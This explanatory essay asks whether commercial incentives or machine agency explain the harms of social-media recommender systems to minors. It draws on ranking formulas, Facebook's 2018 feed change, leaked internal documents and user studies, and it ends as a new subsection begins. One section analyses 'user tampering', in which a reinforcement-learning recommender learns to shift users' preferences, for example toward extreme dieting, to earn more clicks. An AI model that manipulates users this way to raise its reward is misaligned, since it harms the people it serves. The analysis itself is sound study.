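# Whether business incentives or machine agency explain the harms of recommender systems

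## How recommender systems rank posts, and what the dispute is about

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or songs, for each user. Social media feeds, video apps, news sites, music services and online shops all use them. Unlike search, a recommender usually needs no query, so users see a selection as soon as they open the app. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces modern recommenders to the collaborative filtering of the 1990s. Most still work the same way, by finding patterns across users, such as that people who liked one item also liked another.

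Critics blame recommender systems for a range of harms, above all to minors, and there are two competing explanations of those harms. According to the incentive explanation, they come from what earns companies money, what the law permits and what the companies choose to optimise. A platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so its staff build a product that keeps them there. According to the agency explanation, the harms come from the system itself, which pursues a goal in ways that nobody specified and may learn by trial and error to change the people who use it. "Agency" in this sense does not imply consciousness or moral status. How well either explanation fits depends a good deal on how the system produces a feed.

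### From a pool of posts to a feed

Large platforms assemble a feed in roughly the same steps, starting by gathering candidate posts. On Facebook, according to Meta's public account, *Ranking and content*, the pool for posts from a user's own connections holds everything new from friends, followed Pages and joined Groups, except posts flagged for breaking the rules. X, formerly Twitter, fills its "For You" feed both from accounts the user follows and from a global collection of posts. Scoring every post in such a collection with a large model would take too much computation, so faster methods narrow it down first. On Instagram, a few hundred candidates per request reach the late ranking stage, according to *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers.

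For each candidate post, machine-learning models then predict whether the user will like it, comment on it, share it, hide it or, if it is a video, watch it to the end. Meta says the Facebook feed uses more than 100 prediction models and thousands of signals. These signals include past likes and comments, the time a user spends looking at photos, and the phone's battery level. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on feeds and authenticity, calls this reasoning actuarial because the system, like an insurer, estimates what one person will do from what similar people did with similar posts. Much of the estimate may reflect the person's habits rather than the post. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's own past rate of liking posts.

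The software next combines the predictions into a single number for each post. Instagram's engineers call the formula a value model, and in its basic form it is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × predicted probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × predicted probability of a comment) + …

and so on through every reaction that the company has decided to count. Some terms are quantities, such as expected seconds of viewing, and some weights are negative, so that a likely "not interested" pushes a post down. The score is what the recommender maximises, its ranking objective.

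Ordering is then mostly a matter of sorting. The highest score goes on top, with adjustments: Facebook avoids several posts in a row from the same Group, for instance, and inserts recommended posts and advertisements afterwards. *Recommended Selves* points out that this kind of variety usually serves long-term engagement too. (Engagement means measured behaviour such as clicks, comments, watch time and return visits.)

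Finally, the platform records what the user did with the posts and uses those records to train the models for the next round of predictions. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, argue that current recommenders degrade sharply without this continuous logging. The records include reactions only to posts that somebody saw, so the models learn almost nothing about whether the user would have preferred a post that the formula ranked two-hundredth.

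### How the weights decide the order

A recommender system might rank two posts using three predictions about one user. The third is the chance that she would answer yes if a survey asked whether the post was worth her time.

| | Like | Comment | "Worth my time" | Score without survey | Score with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 3.40 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 2.75 |

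Suppose the company weights likes at 1 and comments at 15, and ignores the survey. Post A scores 0.10 + 15 × 0.02 = 0.40, and post B scores 0.05 + 15 × 0.08 = 1.25, so B ranks first. Now the company adds the survey answer with a weight of 5. Post A gains 3.00 and post B gains 1.50, so A ranks first by 3.40 to 2.75. The models' predictions are the same in both cases, and the order reversed because people changed the weights. Any survey weight below about 2.8 would have left B first.

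*Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a study that surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values and compared the feed of accounts each person followed with the feed X recommended. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the recommended feed than posts in line with them. People reply to posts that annoy them, and although replies made up less than seven percent of interactions, X's formula weighted them much more heavily than likes, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, answered that the formula's prediction of whether a user would reply had contributed most to such posts appearing, and that the company knew angry replies were the cause. X had since multiplied that prediction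 by 15 for posts by friends, and Bier said this cut the problem by an order of magnitude. Engadget's writer saw no such improvement in his own feed. Bier's figure is thin evidence for the size of the effect, though his answer is better evidence that X's own staff looked for the cause in the reply prediction.

Platforms frequently change the weights in their ranking formulas, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observed of the formula Twitter released in 2023. That formula already gave negative feedback a high weight. In August 2026, X published its current parameters and much of its ranking code, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's outside reading of the early December 2026 release, puts a like at 0.708 points and a predicted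 "not interested" at minus 55.72, compared with minus 43.2 in August. At the December values, one predicted "not interested" cancels almost 79 likes. Mick notes that at least one switch is missing from the public code, and outsiders cannot check that the published version is the one X runs.

Real platforms also use survey answers in ranking, as in the example. Facebook asks people whether posts were worth their time and predicts the answer for other posts. For Reels, its short-video feed, *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (Meta, 2026) describes a model that predicts how well a video matches the user's interests, trained on answers to a one-question survey. Meta added the model's output to the scoring formula. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ones fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent.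 Because engagement rose too, the test doesn't show whether Meta would keep a term that pleased users but shortened their visits. The survey also asked only about interest, and a teenager with an eating disorder might truthfully report that a dieting video matched her interests very well, even if watching it was bad for her.

Platforms can't drop clicks and comments and rely on surveys alone, because hardly anyone answers surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) calls the answers extremely sparse, but acknowledges that behaviour alone cannot establish how satisfied a user is in absolute terms. Companies fill the gap by predicting survey answers from behaviour, which brings back some of the difficulty of inferring satisfaction from behaviour. The Reels model, for example, takes the main ranking model's predictions as its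 inputs. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) argues that a behaviour deserves a large weight if it reveals a lot about what users value and the models can predict it without much noise. A behaviour may meet only one of these conditions, so the weights have to balance the two.

At Instagram, people choose the weights only indirectly. Chen and colleagues explain that an automated search, run on live users, tunes the weights to raise a few company-wide metrics. People choose those metrics and decide which predictions enter the formula. Because the formula is not itself a learned model, engineers can add a term within hours through a configuration change and remove it just as fast. For five of the six additions that the paper examines, the main metric was the number of sessions, or separate visits to the app.

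The same paper reports a week-long test, on live traffic, of ranking posts partly by the predicted chance that a viewer would share them outside Instagram. Users whose feeds counted that prediction, both in its raw form and relative to the viewer's own habits, shared posts externally 59 percent more than users whose feeds left it out, and had 0.088 percent more sessions. Weights can thus strongly change the behaviour they reward within days while barely changing how often people come back, although Meta regards even small gains in sessions as meaningful at Instagram's scale. The experiment did not measure well-being.

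### Fixed predictors, bandits and reinforcement learners

Everything so far fits a recommender that only predicts and sorts. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) distinguish these "static" systems from two more adaptive designs, and the agency explanation depends largely on this distinction.

A fixed predictor uses past data to estimate how a user will react to each post, then ranks posts by those estimates. Engineers retrain it, perhaps daily, but it does not experiment to learn, and it does not account for how a feed might affect the user later.

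A bandit recommender experiments by sometimes showing a post whose appeal is uncertain, because the reaction will improve later choices. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, and from the gambler who must decide how often to try an unfamiliar machine when a familiar one pays fairly well. The experiments test which posts work for users as they are now.

Designers train a reinforcement learner by trial and error to choose actions that maximise its total reward over time, typically measured in clicks or likes. Suppose ten recommendations remain in a session. Video C has a 0.5 chance of a click and doesn't change the user's tastes, so each of the nine later videos also has a 0.5 chance, for an expected total of 5.0 clicks. Video D has only a 0.3 chance, but it draws the user into a genre where each of the nine later videos has a 0.6 chance, for an expected total of 5.7. A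 fixed predictor shows C, as does a bandit once it has learned the odds. A reinforcement learner that has learned the pattern shows D, because the change in the user's tastes leads to enough later clicks to outweigh the lower chance of a click now.

The arithmetic is the same whether the change is good or bad, so the genre could be astronomy or extreme dieting. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a system learns to change users' preferences or opinions because doing so increases its reward. The agency explanation centers on this possibility.

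People still choose how far ahead a reinforcement learner plans, just as they choose the weight on a comment. They do this by setting its discount factor, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. If each step into the future multiplies a click's value by 0.9, video D still wins. At 0.5, the later clicks hardly count and video C wins.

Accounts differ on how common reinforcement learning is in practice. Lazar and colleagues write that deep reinforcement learning now allocates attention on the large platforms. Two years earlier, Kasirzadeh and Evans said only that platforms such as Facebook had begun to integrate it. The Instagram formula that Chen and colleagues describe appears to differ from both accounts. It adds up separate predictions, and the automated search tests different weights for them on live users. This resembles a bandit that chooses among formulas more than a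 planner that chooses among posts. A platform can combine all of these methods, so readers can infer very little about which kind of system was used from the word "algorithm" in a complaint or headline.

### Ranking, interface features and the harms alleged for minors

A feed also has interface features that don't rank posts. Infinite scroll keeps loading posts, autoplay starts the next video, notifications prompt people to return, and like counts show how many people liked a post. These features are independent of the ranking, so a chronological feed can scroll forever and a heavily personalised one could stop after twenty posts. Stray and colleagues stress that the effects of social media depend on how content appears and what controls users have, as well as on what the recommender selects. *Recommended Selves* likewise warns against thinking that recommendation algorithms alone power platforms.

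The distinction matters for the harms to minors that parents and other critics allege, some of which reached American juries in 2026. Compulsive use, where a child keeps scrolling or returning despite wanting to stop, could stem from well-chosen posts, autoplay, notifications, or all of them together. Late-night notifications may contribute as much to lost sleep as the posts at the top of the feed. Repeated exposure to self-harm or body-image content is the alleged harm most closely tied to ranking. Ranking by a weighted sum of predicted engagement tends to fill a feed with one kind of material that the user has engaged with, a pattern known as a rabbit hole, unless something else in the formula counteracts it. Contact by predators depends mainly on who can find and message a child, but a recommender can contribute by suggesting accounts to follow or showing a child's posts to strangers.

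The research on these allegations is less settled than the public argument. Stray and colleagues describe the evidence on adolescent well-being as mixed, with both positive and negative effects, and add that a recommender's effects are hard to separate from the effects of what users create, watch and share across several platforms. Lazar and colleagues include grooming and body-image anxiety among the harms of online communication, but they call recommenders "attractive scapegoats" for its failings and also consider the evidence for recommenders' causal role mixed.

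### What "what is to blame?" asks

Suppose a fourteen-year-old watches one video about dieting, and within a few weeks her feed contains little else. She begins to skip meals. Asking what is to blame involves three questions.

The causal question is whether a user who was harmed would have come to less harm if one thing had been different and everything else the same. That thing might be the weight given to watch time, the type of learning algorithm, autoplay, or her having a phone at all. Several of these may be causes, since the harm may have depended on each of them.

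Responsibility for harm to a user depends on who knew or should have known about the danger, who could have acted, and who owed her a duty. A part of the system may cause harm without being the kind of thing that can be held responsible. A company may be responsible for a danger that it did not create but could easily have removed. It is not always obvious, however, what a responsible company should do. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder may, or even must, override her expressed wish to see dieting videos.

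It is possible to find ways to reduce the harm without identifying its original cause. For example, a cap on night-time notifications might help a girl whose difficulties began at school. Lazar and colleagues reason this way when they set the dispute over causes aside. They argue that people's behaviour is difficult to change on a large scale, whereas engineers can redesign technical systems, so the systems are worth improving whether or not they are the original cause.

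People easily confuse the questions of cause, responsibility and remedy. A company may still be responsible for a harm after showing that its ranking was not the only cause. A regulator can also find a remedy that works without having found the cause.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations lead to different expectations. If incentives explain the harm, services that earn money from attention should cause more of it than comparable ones that do not. The harm should rise or fall when companies change what their formulas reward, and shrink where the law makes it expensive for them. It should also appear where ranking is quite simple, because a company can lengthen visits by adding notifications and endless scrolling to a plain list.

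Rankings follow revenue only indirectly. Stray and colleagues note that optimising content does not translate directly into revenue in many settings, and that even services funded by advertising often use one recommender for posts and another, with a different objective, for advertisements. A company wants people to return, so its staff measure sessions and daily users and tune the ranking weights to raise those numbers. A fair test of whether business incentives explain the harm has to look for it in these steps.

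If machine agency explains the harm, the harm should grow as systems become more adaptive and plan further ahead. Given the same posts, interface and measure of success, a fixed predictor should do the least damage and a reinforcement learner with a long horizon should do the most. The system should also raise its measure of success in ways its designers didn't expect. Finally, a sufficiently adaptive system should cause harm even under a well-meaning owner, such as a news publisher that doesn't intend to make money from its recommender.

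Surprise is the weakest of these signs. A formula that gives heavy weight to replies, a poor proxy for what people want, can fill a feed with provocative posts that nobody asked for, even if the system does no planning. Supporting the agency explanation requires evidence of a harmful strategy that appears only when the system can plan. Evidence that the harm changes with the weights is also ambiguous, because a reinforcement learner would also behave differently if its designers changed its reward. The informative comparisons vary either the learner or the objective and keep the other fixed.

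Both explanations can also be true at once. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that, in studies of news and social media, reinforcement learning produced significantly higher engagement than fixed predictors and bandits. A company that earns money from engagement therefore has a commercial reason to install the kind of system that is dangerous according to the agency explanation. Finding that such a system had learned to change its users would not explain why it was installed.

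## The case that business incentives explain the harm

The incentive explanation has four premises. First, advertising revenue rises with the attention a platform gets. Second, companies therefore rank posts to maximise engagement. Third, what engages people differs from what they want on reflection. Fourth, the companies learned that their products were doing harm and did not change the design. If all four are true, ordinary commercial decisions produced the harm, without the software having any strategy of its own. But some premises have better support than others, and the most detailed internal documents on what a company knew concern political anger rather than harm to children.

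### Attention and advertising revenue

Meta earns almost all of its revenue from advertising, which brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Advertising revenue is the number of impressions, or times an advertisement is shown, multiplied by the average price of each. Impressions rose 10 percent over the year and the average price rose 14 percent, which together roughly account for the 26 percent growth in advertising revenue.

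Attention affects revenue mainly through impressions. A company can show more advertisements by attracting more people, keeping each person longer, or placing more advertisements among the posts. For the second quarter, Meta (2026) reported 14 percent more impressions but only 3 percent more daily users, so the average user saw about 11 percent more advertisements. That could mean longer visits, denser advertising or both. Revenue rises with attention if nothing else changes, but Meta's revenue could also grow for some time without anyone spending more time on Instagram.

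Few people dispute that social media businesses rely on capturing attention for advertising. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a scholarly review, describes their business models this way and adds that the aim of keeping users entertained is too general to settle which post to show a particular person at a particular moment. Engineers need something they can measure and predict for each post, and clicks, comments and watch time are plentiful.

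### Why platforms rank by engagement

Platforms rank by engagement because it brings people back, according to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms, compares the platforms' ordinary feeds with chronological ones. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. The ordinary feeds also ranked posts partly by quality, so engagement predictions may not account for the whole difference.

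"Companies maximise engagement" can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective. The highest level is company-wide goals, such as revenue and daily users. The second is the goals of individual teams, which measure their progress over six to twelve months by comparing users who receive their new features with users who don't. The third is the results of one- or two-week tests, which companies usually use to decide whether to launch a change. The lowest is the predicted clicks and comments in the ranking formula.

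Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, deny in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* that companies simply optimise for engagement to improve their profits, even at users' expense. They write that Instagram's goal is "user value" rather than the longest possible visit, and that it refuses to recommend some sensationalist or misleading posts however much engagement they attract.

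The companies have an obvious interest in this account, but the workshop supports part of it. Five of the seven platforms reported using surveys about individual posts, and most platforms give substantial weight to quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who is viewing it. Companies also have a commercial reason to rank for quality. Facebook removed some of the quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active, with about 0.4 percent more impressions, but after two years it was less active than users with the full ranking. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time fell by 0.5 percent in three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group.

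A launch test of one or two weeks would probably have given the wrong answer in both cases. So the profit motive can favour better posts if a company waits long enough to see the benefit. A more accurate premise is that companies pursue retention, meaning people coming back, and mainly use engagement to achieve it. Whether this benefits users depends on why they come back. Companies add surveys and quality scores partly because these can help retention, and partly to satisfy advertisers, regulators and their own consciences.

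### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He cited research finding that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. Internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. In a training video, an employee gave both reasons, describing an "ethical duty" to users and adding that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

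Staff produced the first version in little more than a month. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how they chose the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(Hagey and Horwitz report that some event replies were worth 30 points.) A comment counted as significant if it had at least five words or word-like units. Staff then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points, while a like was worth 1 point before any multiplier.

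To set the points, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The points therefore partly reflected what would keep users producing content for Facebook. Many of those surveyed put little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with enough text earned 30 points.

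The change worked commercially. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Facebook had predicted, while Metz describes an internal note that recorded gains in revenue and in time spent looking at the News Feed. Staff relied on the metric less when it stopped helping. In India, using it reduced daily use among people with Android phones, and by September 2018 Facebook was mixing in more video in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions. This is strong evidence that Facebook promoted "meaningful" interaction as a means of getting people to return.

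Facebook staff also found side effects of the change. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained in 2018 that the most divisive posts were spreading best and that his employees felt pressure to make bad content. That November, a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and domains. Other researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted the party's posts from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative.

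Publishers and parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for what they chose to post, and the Polish figure is a team's estimate of its own conduct. User surveys also gave mixed results. Hagey and Horwitz report that in the summer of 2018 many users felt their feeds had got worse. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal test in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. They also cite a Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being after six months, although Zuckerberg had justified the change by its benefits for well-being.

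Even so, the episode fits the incentive explanation well. Facebook wanted more comments and its formula favored posts that drew them, so people who depended on Facebook for an audience wrote such posts. The documents describe strategic adaptation only by publishers and political parties, and a ranking system with no ability to plan could have rewarded it.

### What people do and what they want on reflection

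This matters mainly because people also comment on and watch things they aren't glad to see. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content."

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how this happens. It compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants. Each post appeals to the impulsive self with probability p. If it does, the user continues to the next post without deciding whether to stay. Otherwise, the reflective self decides.

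The reflective self gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough. After each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every post also costs W, the value of whatever the user could have been doing elsewhere. If a visit is worth making at all, the user sees an average of 1/(1 − q) posts that the reflective self wants, followed by p/(1 − p) posts that the user watches only on impulse. The expected net value of a visit is therefore

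(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1. The table shows what happens when a company changes the mix of posts.

| Mix of posts | q | p | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Length of visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4.0 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1.0 |
| More interesting | 0.923 | 0.5 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
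| Extremely tempting | 0.90 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4.0 |

The tempting mix and the interesting mix both lengthen the average visit from 11 posts to 14, so a company that measures only the length of visits can't tell that the tempting mix makes the user worse off and the interesting mix makes her better off. With the extremely tempting mix, the user's reflective self foresees a loss and doesn't open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some users spend more and more time on a platform and then suddenly quit.

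The model poses a problem for the incentive explanation, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy. The company mistakenly treats behaviour as proof of preference, and a charity could do the same. Incentives matter more once somebody suspects the mistake. A company that sells advertising earns about as much from a 14-post visit of either kind, so it has less reason than a charity to find out which kind it is producing. It still has some reason, because users who quit see no advertisements. The model also suggests that return visits are a better measure of a feed than minutes, since the reflective self decides whether to open the app. This makes Facebook's aim of increasing sessions look better, although a notification can also prompt a visit on impulse.

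Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what Twitter's engagement ranking showed users with what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

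Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking chose, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological set. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Readers felt 0.27 standard deviations angrier after reading the ranked tweets, but also 0.12 happier.

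Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by their stated preferences. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same, so ranking by what people say they want may have drawbacks too. The study covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The results support the third premise for political posts on one platform. For all other posts taken together, users rated Twitter's ranking marginally better than chronological order.

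Later work on X suggests that the gap depends on which behaviour a company rewards. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 users and found that X amplified posts at odds with their basic values. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those the ranking amplified. Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, but replies matched them poorly, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. In a replication, amplification remained misaligned for Democrats but was very slightly aligned for Republicans. The behavioural data covered only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say their explanation, that replies cause the misalignment, still needs a causal test. If they are right, a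 company could narrow the gap considerably by giving less weight to replies, while still ranking by engagement.

### A product that people use and would rather nobody had

People can also use a platform without any lapse of self-control and still wish it didn't exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) calls this a product market trap. As more people join a platform, those who stay off it miss more of what their friends are saying and doing. Eventually a person who preferred life before the platform joins because being the only one not on it is worse.

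They tested the idea on more than 1,000 American college students, with real money at stake. The students stated how much they would need to be paid, or would themselves pay, to deactivate an app for four weeks. A randomly chosen offer could then take effect, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Current users gave these average answers:

| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
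|---|---|---|
| The student alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| The student, while researchers also ask other participants to stop | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| The student and all other participants at the university | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

When students who didn't use the apps were included, the average payment to deactivate the apps for everyone rose to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Asked why they kept using an app they would like everyone to lose, 40 percent of the TikTok users and 76 percent of the Instagram users gave fear of missing out as the main reason. Only 5 percent would have preferred a world without a maps app, which has no social component.

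The size of the effect depends on how the researchers ask. In the money experiment, 60 percent of TikTok users put a negative value on the app, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, 46 percent put a negative value on the app and 57 percent preferred a world without it. The shares should perhaps differ, because giving up an app for four weeks on one campus is different from abolishing it. The participants were all adults, and younger teenagers may feel the pressure more or less strongly.

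If many people use a platform so as not to be left out, retention is poor evidence that they are satisfied. Arcamona and colleagues argue that a company that wants to last has to look after its users, and the Facebook and YouTube experiments with quality terms partly support this. But a student who opens Instagram every day so as not to be left out raises the company's daily users as much as one who enjoys it. The company profits from this trap without having to design a bad ranking. It doesn't have to sell advertising either, since a subscription service that everyone's friends had joined could hold people in the same way. Bursztyn and colleagues think the case for regulation is strongest for features of platforms and algorithms that aggravate the fear of being left out.

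### What the companies knew

The best evidence that a company knew of harm and limited its efforts to fix it comes from the Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. From 2017 Facebook's ranking counted an emoji reaction as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. A staff member warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait (excerpted in Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*). In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

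Staff also proposed fixes. One was to reduce a term that raised a post's ranking if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Reducing the term for political and health posts cut the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then proposed extending the change to other topics. In an April 2020 memo about her meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

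This memo shows an executive making a repair conditional on engagement, although it is one employee's record of one meeting. But Facebook had already made the change for political and health posts. It also cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points and in September 2020 announced a further cut to zero. The motives for that decision were mixed, since a planning document records that staff consulted the communications department on whether zero or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

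Facebook's answers address different parts of the charge. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some ways, and that the company has a team to find and reduce the damage. A spokesperson told Metz that the 2018 change was no "sea change", because the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. Andy Stone, another spokesperson, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Stone's point bears on how much of the division Facebook caused, but it doesn't explain why the company hesitated over a fix its own staff recommended.

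Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* mentions that the Journal also reported, in the same 2021 series, that Facebook knew of Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers. Documents from Massachusetts's 2023 case against Meta give more detail about design. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2021 Meta document on a setting that hides like counts. When users had to switch it on, 0.72 percent did, whereas 35 percent left it on when it was the default. According to internal documents from 2022, young users rarely change their settings, and some found changing notification settings "overwhelming".

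Meta therefore knew that a protective setting does little if users have to find it themselves. That makes pointing to the settings menu a weaker answer to complaints about notifications. But an internal Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent and had no effect on general well-being. Meta might therefore have left likes visible to protect usage, or because it judged the benefit too small to bother with.

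In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google negligent towards a young user. According to EPIC's *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), the public evidence shows that the companies knew infinite scroll, notifications and some forms of amplification were harming children, and used them anyway to boost usage. EPIC campaigns for such liability and had filed briefs in similar cases. The companies have argued in this litigation that users' content, not their own conduct, caused the harm. Leaks and lawsuits are also more likely to reveal incriminating documents than memos about problems that staff fixed. Incriminating documents can show who knew of a danger and when, but they are poor evidence of how often a company ignored its researchers.

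### Why some firms and features do more harm than others

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X all sell advertising, so that alone can't explain why one does more harm than another. In the campus experiment, TikTok users would pay four times as much as Instagram users for everyone to leave the app together. Pinterest also sells advertising, yet its staff have warned publicly that "optimizing purely for user engagement" can surface low-quality or even harmful content, as MediaPost reports. Facebook cut the points it gave an angry reaction when ranking posts from 5 to 1.5 and then to zero, without changing its business model.

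Some incentives do vary, depending on whether usage is falling, which metric a team has to raise, how long its tests run and how much bad publicity the company expects. Falling engagement in 2017 helps explain why Facebook changed its formula when it did. But it's easy to find a motive after a decision has been made. If greed explains why Facebook gave comments extra weight, and fear of bad press explains why it removed that weight, then no decision could count against the explanation. A testable version would predict that companies quickly adopt repairs that don't reduce engagement and delay those that do. Stepanov's memo fits this prediction, but a test would need a record of many proposed repairs, including those that never caused a dispute.

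Incentives are even less able to explain why some features do more harm than others. Autoplay, notifications and a tempting feed can all raise usage, so a company has the same reason to build each one. How much harm each does depends on the user and the posts. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the effects of autoplay vary with the content, much as automatically refilling a bowl has different effects when it holds salad than when it holds chips. Incentives may therefore explain why a company keeps features that raise usage, but not which of those features will harm a particular teenager.

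Feeds without engagement ranking still show harmful posts, and can show more of them. In the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds raised the share of untrustworthy content by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. Twitter users with chronological feeds saw "marginally abusive" posts at a rate about 8 percent higher than users with ranked feeds. The platforms' ordinary rankings included measures of quality, which may explain the difference, so these results don't justify ranking by engagement alone.

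They also leave the incentive explanation largely untested, because the companies kept selling ads shown to both groups. Mastodon, a social network with chronological feeds and no advertising, differs from Facebook in its funding, ranking, size and users. If Mastodon's users turned out to be better off, any of these differences could be the reason.

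## How much harm to minors comes from ranking, from interface features and from use itself

Both explanations assume that social media harms minors and that some identifiable part of it does the harm. The evidence for the first assumption is considerably better. Most studies of teenagers measure hours of use, and an hour on Instagram combines ranked posts, infinite scroll, notifications, messages from friends and perhaps an hour of lost sleep. Experiments can isolate one of these causes, but nearly all have adult participants, and researchers designed many of them to measure political attitudes.

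### Studies that follow children over time

A one-time survey can't show whether social media makes children unhappy or unhappy children use it more. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, for example, covers 8,466 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, England, and estimates how much limiting screen time would reduce anxiety and depression. The estimate holds only if the screen time caused the symptoms. Studies that follow the same children over several years are more informative.

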